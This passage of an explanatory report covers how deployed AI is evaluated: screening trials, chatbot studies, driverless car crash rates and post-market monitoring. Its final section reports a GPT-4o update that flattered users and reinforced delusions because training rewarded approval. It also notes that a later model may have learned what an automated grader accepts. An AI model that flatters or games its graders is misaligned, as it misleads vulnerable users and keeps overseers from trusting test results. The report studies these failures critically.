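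Sensitivity has the same weakness. The published rates imply that screening caught about 260 cancers in the control group and missed about 93. Suppose a new program found the same 260 plus 80 harmless tumours and missed the same 93. Sensitivity would rise from 74 to 79 percent without benefiting any of the women screened.

The rates for the AI group imply about 340 cancers caught at screening and 82 interval cancers, which is roughly 80 more detections than in the control group but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If all the extra cancers caught at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group would have had about 80 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light later, or never.

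The extra detections may still have helped, since finding a cancer several years early can make treatment easier and more successful. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48, though Gommers and colleagues present this as a description, not a tested result. Later screening rounds could help show whether the software found dangerous cancers early or mostly found harmless ones, because the number of cancers left to find in the AI group should fall much more in the first case. Deaths from breast cancer would be the most meaningful outcome, but measuring the effect on them would take many years.

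### What a non-inferiority result allows a regulator to conclude

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. A regulator therefore cannot conclude that the software prevents interval cancers.

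The researchers had designed the study as a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20 percent. The top of the range was 18 percent, so the software narrowly passed.

At the control group's rate, a programme that screens a million women would have 1,760 interval cancers. The trial's range runs from about 620 fewer with AI to about 320 more, and the margin allowed an increase of up to about 350. A regulator can conclude that a larger increase is unlikely under the trial's conditions, but whether a smaller one would be acceptable is a value judgment.

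That judgment depends on what the new method offers. A screening service that cannot find enough radiologists might accept a small risk of more interval cancers if the time saved lets it screen women who would otherwise wait for months. Software that saved no time and cost more would need a better result than "not much worse". The Swedish result makes a good case for AI-supported screening because the workload fell, the best estimate for interval cancers was favourable, and false alarms did not increase. The interval cancer result alone would make a much weaker case.

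### What random assignment adds and what it costs

Both trials measured a deployment effect by assigning people to groups at random. Simply comparing patients who choose to use chatbots with those who don't would be less reliable, because chatbot users may be younger, healthier or better at describing symptoms, and any of these could explain a difference in their decisions. If the groups are large, random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between them, including differences nobody recorded, and leaves the AI as the only systematic difference.

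Even a reassuring result is hard to use without a comparison group. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched a chatbot interview patients at one hospital. They never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study is valuable as an early safety check because it involved real patients, unlike the Oxford study. But zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, and nobody knows how many problems would have come up if the hospital had used a nurse or a paper form instead.

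The cost of a trial depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, and had their data within eight weeks because every participant gave an answer that could be scored immediately. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000 and can take two years to appear. With 10,000 women instead of 106,000, the Swedish researchers would have expected about nine interval cancers in one group and eight in the other, too few to compare the groups usefully. They published the result nearly five years after the first woman joined.

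The cheaper trial also measured something less relevant to patient care. Its participants were not ill, frightened or in pain, and nobody suffered if they chose wrongly. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better than symptoms they had read about, or worse because they were in distress. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with written cases, which seems a sensible way to limit cost and danger.

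### When a randomised comparison breaks down

A trial cannot clearly measure the effect of a product that keeps changing. Suppose the share of right decisions is ten percentage points lower with the original version of a chatbot than in the control group, and ten points higher after an update halfway through the trial. The average effect will be zero, even though both versions affected decisions. Researchers can fix the version for the length of the trial, but the product they tested may no longer be sold when they publish the results. They can also record which version each participant used and analyse the versions separately, but this requires more participants and depends on the developer disclosing when it changes the model. Hua and colleagues had to test OpenAI's model under a name that always refers to the latest version, so another team using the same name later might be testing a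 different model.

Trial results can also leave out failures. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes did not respond before the connection timed out, so the researchers replaced 98 participants. That was reasonable for a study of how people use a chatbot's advice, but a health service deciding whether to buy the chatbot would want to count those people, since a patient who gets no reply has not been helped.

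The control group may use AI too. Flashman reports that patients now ask chatbots about symptoms where they once used Google, so a control group free to use its normal sources will increasingly include chatbot users. Suppose a chatbot improves people's decisions by ten percentage points, everyone in the treatment group uses it, and 40 percent of the control group use something equally good. The trial will measure an improvement of six points. A health service can use that figure to judge what offering the chatbot would add to what people already do, but it understates the benefit of using a chatbot over not using one, which is what a regulator needs to know when asking whether chatbots help at all.

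The Chinese researchers avoided this by barring the search group from using chatbots, but that makes the comparison less like ordinary life, especially now that search results include AI answers. Breda and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot with one another. This design works even if nobody is willing to go without AI, and it is an excellent way to improve a product, but it cannot show whether people should use the product at all. Trials with an AI-free group are therefore best run early, before people depend on the tool.

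The results also may not apply elsewhere. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a model that performs well at one hospital may do worse at another because its patients and data are different, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to eliminate, so its workload would not fall by 44 percent. A country that screens women less often than Sweden, where most women are invited every 18 to 24 months, leaves more time for cancers to appear between rounds. Repeating the trial in every hospital would be impractical, but a hospital could run a shadowing study for a few months, comparing the software's risk scores with the radiologists' findings.

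### Approving a product that will change

Regulators of medical devices start from a product's *intended use*, much as the EU's AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose. Screening software might be approved to sort mammograms from women without symptoms and mark suspicious areas for a radiologist. This gives the regulator a specific claim to test. A hospital that used the same software to decide without a radiologist which women have cancer would be going beyond the approved use, and the Swedish trial would not support that practice.

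Intended use works much less well as a test for general chatbots. In most countries, a company that sells software to diagnose headaches is selling a medical device. A company whose chatbot answers questions about headaches, recipes and tax can say that the chatbot provides general information and does not replace a doctor, and medical device rules usually won't apply. Yet either product may advise a person with a bleed around the brain to lie down. A regulator judging by function would look at how many people ask a chatbot about symptoms and what they do afterwards, regardless of its terms of use.

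Software updates are a problem even for a product with a narrow use. Requiring new approval for every change could leave patients stuck for months with a version that has known faults, but requiring none could let the approved product gradually turn into an untested one. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, to agree to a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes could bring. The manufacturer can then release updates that stay within the plan without applying again. Regulators in the UK, the US and Canada published joint principles for such plans in 2023. Once its rules for medical devices apply, the EU's AI Act will also exempt changes that a provider specified in advance from a new assessment.

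For screening software, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from a new type of X-ray machine. Before release, the new version would have to perform at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of old mammograms, including some from women who later had interval cancers. This test could take days instead of years, but it would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores. If the new version sent fewer mammograms to a second reader, or marked so many harmless spots that radiologists began to ignore the marks, interval cancers could increase even though the model had passed. A good plan would therefore limit how much an update may change the radiologists' work, and require a new trial for any update that exceeds the limit.

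### Monitoring after approval

The UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use, according to Harvey. The measures include conditional authorisation, which lets a manufacturer sell a product on conditions such as collecting more evidence, and duties to monitor products after release. The Swedish trial shows why regulators find this attractive. If they had required results on interval cancers before any hospital could use such software, women would have waited almost five years for it, and the approved version would have been out of date.

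The objection is that monitoring after approval is often weak or unfunded. Harvey thinks the new approach could benefit both patients and developers, but only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring. Before approval, a manufacturer that wants to sell its product has a strong reason to produce evidence. Once the product is on sale, more evidence can only confirm what customers already believe or cost the manufacturer money. Hospitals have the patient records but rarely have spare staff to analyse them.

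Good monitoring is also hard for a single hospital. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would expect 31 interval cancers at the AI group's rate. If the software got worse and the rate rose by a fifth, it would expect 37. But chance alone could easily produce any number from about 20 to 42, so the hospital would probably not notice. If 25 such hospitals combined their records, they would expect 775 interval cancers in a normal year and 930 after the same decline, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Somebody would have to pay to collect those records, link them to cancer diagnoses and record which version of the software each hospital was using.

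Even combined records would reveal the problem only after women had developed cancers that screening missed. Hospitals therefore also need earlier warning signs, such as the share of mammograms that the software sends to a second reader. If that share fell from 12 percent to 5 percent in the week after an update, a hospital could return that same day to using two readers for every mammogram, provided it still employed enough radiologists. A hospital that had cut its radiologists in line with the 44 percent saving in workload would not have enough, so regulators should decide how much spare capacity a hospital must keep before it relies on the software.

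## Driverless cars and crash rates

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated cars to the federal government, so there is a pooled record of them. Waymo also publishes how far its driverless taxis travel, which lets researchers compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. However, the car industry usually sorts automated cars by "level", which describes the driver's job and gives little information about the car's crash record.

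### What a Level 2 label leaves out

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation by how much of the driving a person still has to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains them in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). With a Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 system can drive unsupervised in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no supervision within set conditions, which might include staying in a particular city. Level 5, which would work everywhere, does not exist yet.

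The levels help establish who is supposed to watch the road, but they don't show whether anyone is watching. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The system was correctly labelled Level 2 throughout, but some drivers used it as if it were Level 4. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

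*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that evaluators of Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, FSD (Supervised), should treat driver monitoring and the interface as parts of the system. It quotes company figures of about 1.5 million miles per minor collision with the system, against 0.23 million for an average driver. The first figure is for the software and a supervising human together, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. The average driver's figure also includes many old cars with no safety technology.

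### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named makers and operators of Level 2 and more automated driving systems to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash met certain other criteria. These include a death, a trip to hospital or the involvement of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. The 30-second window matters because the system may switch off, or the driver may take the wheel, just before impact.

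Operators of driverless cars originally had to report almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Since 16 June 2025, an amended order has set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the change as part of an effort to streamline reporting. NHTSA also removed the zip code from the form, then restored it that September. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned a permanent rule to replace it. Companies evidently kept reporting, because the federal file that Jang (2026) analysed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* runs to August 2026.

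The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers, began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, each had to report the same crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation in use and a usable description. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of these to the police.

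Even an accurate crash count does not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. In Phoenix, Waymo's driverless cars had 10 such crashes in 2023 and 20 in 2024, but their rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 per million miles because they drove 6.5 million miles in the first year and 20.9 million in the second. Zoox, another operator, had 10 such crashes in the whole study against Waymo's 89, but nobody outside Zoox can tell which company had the lower rate, because companies do not have to report their mileage. Tesla accounts for most Level 2 crash reports, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of its fleet than to greater risk per mile.

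Jang used the reports without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This method works for every operator, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often, because an operator could have twice the human rate of every type of crash and still have the same mix.

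### Waymo's record against human drivers

Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles driven by people. They took the human drivers' crashes from state police records and their mileage from federal road statistics, for the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Three researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and decided whether a person would have reported it, ignoring damage to expensive sensors that an ordinary car doesn't have.

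| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate divided by people's (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
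| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate. The figure for cyclists is based on only three crashes, so although it looks worrying, the true rate could be anywhere from well under half to more than three times the human rate.

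In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse. Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts 9 injury crashes involving cyclists against an expected 65, which largely resolves the earlier concern about cyclists.

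### Disputes over the human baseline

Trips were not randomly assigned to Waymo or human drivers, so the result depends on choosing comparable human drivers. Location makes a large difference. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. The IIHS figures in the table are divided by 0.68 to make the same correction.

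| City | IIHS baseline, injury crashes per million miles | IIHS baseline with the correction | Waymo's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two baselines are almost the same. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is more than three times as high as the IIHS one, probably in large part because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo drives mostly in the dense city. Waymo's baseline therefore seems fairer. The company's injury rate there is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its own baseline and 64 percent below the corrected IIHS one. Waymo's cars do better than both baselines, but the 90 percent figure is less certain than it looks because much of the advantage depends on which baseline is used.

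The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent rather than 82 percent. Teoh and colleagues instead left out Waymo crashes that a person probably would not have reported, and still found a large reduction.

Weather is harder to account for, because none of Waymo's cities in the data gets much snow. Waymo replies that the human drivers in its baseline did not face snow either. That makes the comparison fair for Phoenix but provides no evidence about Minneapolis. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

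About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Across all driverless operators, Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 percent. This is good evidence for a lower crash rate, but empty cars still account for part of the lower injury figures.

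The average human driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the baseline, which suits a taxi service better. But its crash rates ran from about 14 to 64 per million miles, far above those in police records, because they include minor contacts.

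IIHS's independence partly answers the objection that Waymo is assessing its own safety, and anyone can download Waymo's data and check the calculations. But IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on operators' descriptions of crashes. Jang used a language model to read such descriptions and found that its output tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model's output matched this in only seven. Insurance claims are useful here because the person who suffered the loss initiates them.

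A simpler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the figure of 1.9 makes driverless cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

### A crash that an average would have hidden

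In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road that month. It did not fully report what had happened, which led to a consent order with NHTSA in 2024.

This crash counts as one in a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes serious enough to report, and removing this one would lower the total by about 2 percent. An analysis of who caused the crash might not count it against Cruise at all, because a human driver hit the pedestrian first. But it revealed a dangerous failure mode. The software pulled over, which is usually sensible after a collision, without recognising that a person was under the car. Every Cruise car running that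 software could have done the same.

Only someone who reads individual incident reports will find a failure like this, so detailed reports are worth keeping even when the average looks excellent. But Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every description "unsustainable" as fleets grow, and they want NHTSA to require standard codes for damage and crash type, along with mileage by month and place.

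### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, and the rate has mostly been somewhat higher since. A driverless fleet with the same death rate as in 2013 would have a 34 percent chance (e^(−1.09)) of causing no deaths over 100 million miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

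We can be 95 percent confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers if it drives so far without a death that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Solving e^(−1.09*m*) = 0.05, where *m* is the distance in hundreds of millions of miles, gives *m* = 2.75, or about 275 million miles. If one person dies, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. A fleet that really causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers needs roughly 6 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, at the same level of confidence, that it is safer.

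Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately. The figure of 1.09 also covers all American roads, including freeways. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, they would have had 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but there was a one in three chance of that even if its cars were no safer.

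Less severe crashes are more common, so we can judge their rates much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Waymo's latest figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 for human drivers. This is strong evidence about serious injuries and makes a lower death rate likely, since speeding and inattention cause both deaths and serious injuries. It is weaker evidence about failures that human drivers don't have, such as dragging someone while pulling over.

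The calculation also treats every mile as a separate trial. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but thousands of driverless cars run the same software. A faulty update or a cyberattack could affect all of them at once, and hundreds of millions of ordinary miles would not rule that out. A good record is useful for judging the risk of rare, severe harms, but regulators also need evidence they can gather before those harms occur, such as results from simulations and test attacks, and reports of near misses.

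Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is persuasive if the cars are slightly safer, but establishing such a small difference takes billions of miles of driving.

### What changes after a software update

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, then installs a bad update that triples the rate to 1.8. After another 20 million miles, the overall rate has risen only to 0.69, so the car still looks much safer than a human driver.

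Looking at each software version separately would reveal this problem only for common crashes. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software every four weeks, each version gets 16 million miles. At Waymo's current rate, that means about 11 injury crashes, and a doubling to 21 would probably stand out. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.17 deaths over the same distance, so a version twice as deadly would most likely kill nobody before the next one replaced it.

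Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. It also checks each release against its own safety criteria before using it. Pooling is reasonable for estimating Waymo's effect on road safety so far. But the decision to release the next version must depend on the company's own tests, and outsiders know much less about those tests than about its crashes.

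### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard than average human driving. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". If average drivers crashed four times per million miles and careful ones twice, a car that crashed three times would compare favorably in an American comparison but fall short of the British standard.

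In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). They mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. A minister must consider them when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

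One respondent to an earlier request for evidence and one participant in the government's public workshops suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined because British fleets will be too small to produce significant results for some time, and because collision figures arrive only after the decision to allow a car on the road. Both reasons follow from the arithmetic above. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* suggests that the public also finds it easier to think about safety in terms of behaviour than collision figures. Workshop participants could easily describe how a careful driver behaves, although they found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

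The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles have begun turning the standard into a test by adapting the framework that human examiners use. They intend to use the test first for commercial pilot schemes and later for full authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane-keeping, in which the benchmark would be a driver good enough to begin training as an examiner.

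A driving examiner who watches a learner handle junctions well for less than an hour can reasonably assume that the learner also knows not to drive off with a person under the car, but that assumption is much less safe for software. The draft allows simulation and track tests, which could include a pedestrian lying under the vehicle, but it does not specify the scenarios or the pass mark. The government also assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will have the same safety outcomes. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The draft does include a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

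Once driverless cars are in use, the government must report every year on whether they meet the standard. To do that, it will need the crash rate of drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, but police records do not show how far such people drive. Insurers that track their customers' driving with a device in the car may have the best data for an estimate.

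## A ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattery, and monitoring in use

A harmful conversation with a chatbot may be recorded only in the developer's logs, whereas a car crash usually leaves a police record. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a failure mode researchers call *sycophancy*. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but the company withdrew it within days of seeing how it behaved with the public.

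### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

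Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10 percent of the total score, the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply scores higher once approval makes up more than a third of the total, so near that point a small change in the weights can reverse which reply training rewards.

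User feedback favours flattery because people rate an answer before they know how the advice turns out. Someone who is told their plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today and lose their savings next year. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, had already found that models of human preferences often score a well-written sycophantic answer higher than a more accurate one.

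### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of prompts, checked it for safety and had experts try it. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users liked the update. They were also more likely to return to this version daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

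The A/B test measured a deployment effect, but only on approval and usage. Training had just pushed the model towards winning approval, so a good result was likely whether or not the advice had improved. A separate measure, such as experts' ratings of whether the advice was sound, could have produced a different result.

Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which objected to the model's over-the-top validation. They also report that employees set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the user data than to these concerns. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although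 its published rules for models discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

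OpenAI responded quickly, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An A/B test against the current version can't reveal a fault that both versions share, so each update in a series could add a little flattery and still pass.

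Complaints have a similar weakness, because people who believe the flattery have no reason to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine needed hospital treatment. These cases were not limited to the four days of the April update, and they don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis. But OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of distress, so the company was poorly placed to find these cases.

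After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases with behavioural problems even if the A/B results looked good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus. The product's function had changed, but OpenAI's tests were still based on an older idea of its purpose.

### What OpenAI measures now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of three problems and how well an updated GPT-5 responded to them.

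| Problem | Users showing signs in a week | Acceptable answers on a hard automated test, August model → October model | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The percentages in the second column are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million.

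The improvement was much larger on the automated test than in the clinicians' ratings. On psychosis and mania, unacceptable answers on the test fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent, while clinicians counted 39 percent fewer bad answers than from GPT-4o. One would expect the clinicians' figure to be larger, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in such emergencies when it launched in August. The conversations may have differed, which could explain part of the gap. But OpenAI uses the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned what the automated grader accepts, much as GPT-4o learned what earned a thumbs-up.

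The clinicians are not a perfect standard either, since they agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. If half the answers were bad, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so the clinicians were about midway between guessing and perfect agreement.

A developer's tests also tend to compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both results could be true, because a product can improve and still not be good enough for children.

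### What flattery does to people

These tests of answers don't show how the answers affect users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments that offer some evidence. People exposed to a sycophantic AI were less likely to say that they should apologise or change their behaviour, and more likely to think they were right. They were also more likely to say they would use the AI again. If they do, a developer that treats returning users as a sign of quality will tend to select for flattery. The experiments recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did afterwards.

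OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, appeared a month before the failed update. The research included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

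Researchers have also analysed the chat logs of delusional users. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots frequently reinforced these users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. Such logs can help researchers understand how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often this happens among all users, because the study selected people who had become delusional.

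### Studying conversations without reading them all

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Reading more messages would also intrude on people's privacy. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a language model to do most of the reading. The model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "advice about a breakup". Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few users, so an analyst sees only common patterns and their sizes.

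This can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but the privacy threshold can hide rare harms. Suppose analysts study a million conversations and the tool drops any group with fewer than 1,000 users. A delusion that appears in 0.05 percent of conversations involves at most 500 people, so the tool will drop it or include it in a broader group such as "spiritual questions". A lower threshold would reveal it but make individuals easier to identify. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that the tool cannot definitively determine what users intend, and that findings about one AI system may not apply to another.

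Developers can instead measure a known problem by having a language model judge each conversation against written criteria, but a small error rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

### How a 99 percent accurate test finds mostly false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations, or 0.1 percent, involve a dangerous delusion. The judge flags 90 percent of these (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of the others (its specificity).

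| | Delusion | No delusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 1.089 percent of conversations, almost 11 times the true rate, and only one flag in 12 is correct. A company that called emergency contacts after every flag would needlessly alarm about 11 families for each one with reason to worry.

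If we know the judge's error rates, we can correct the estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

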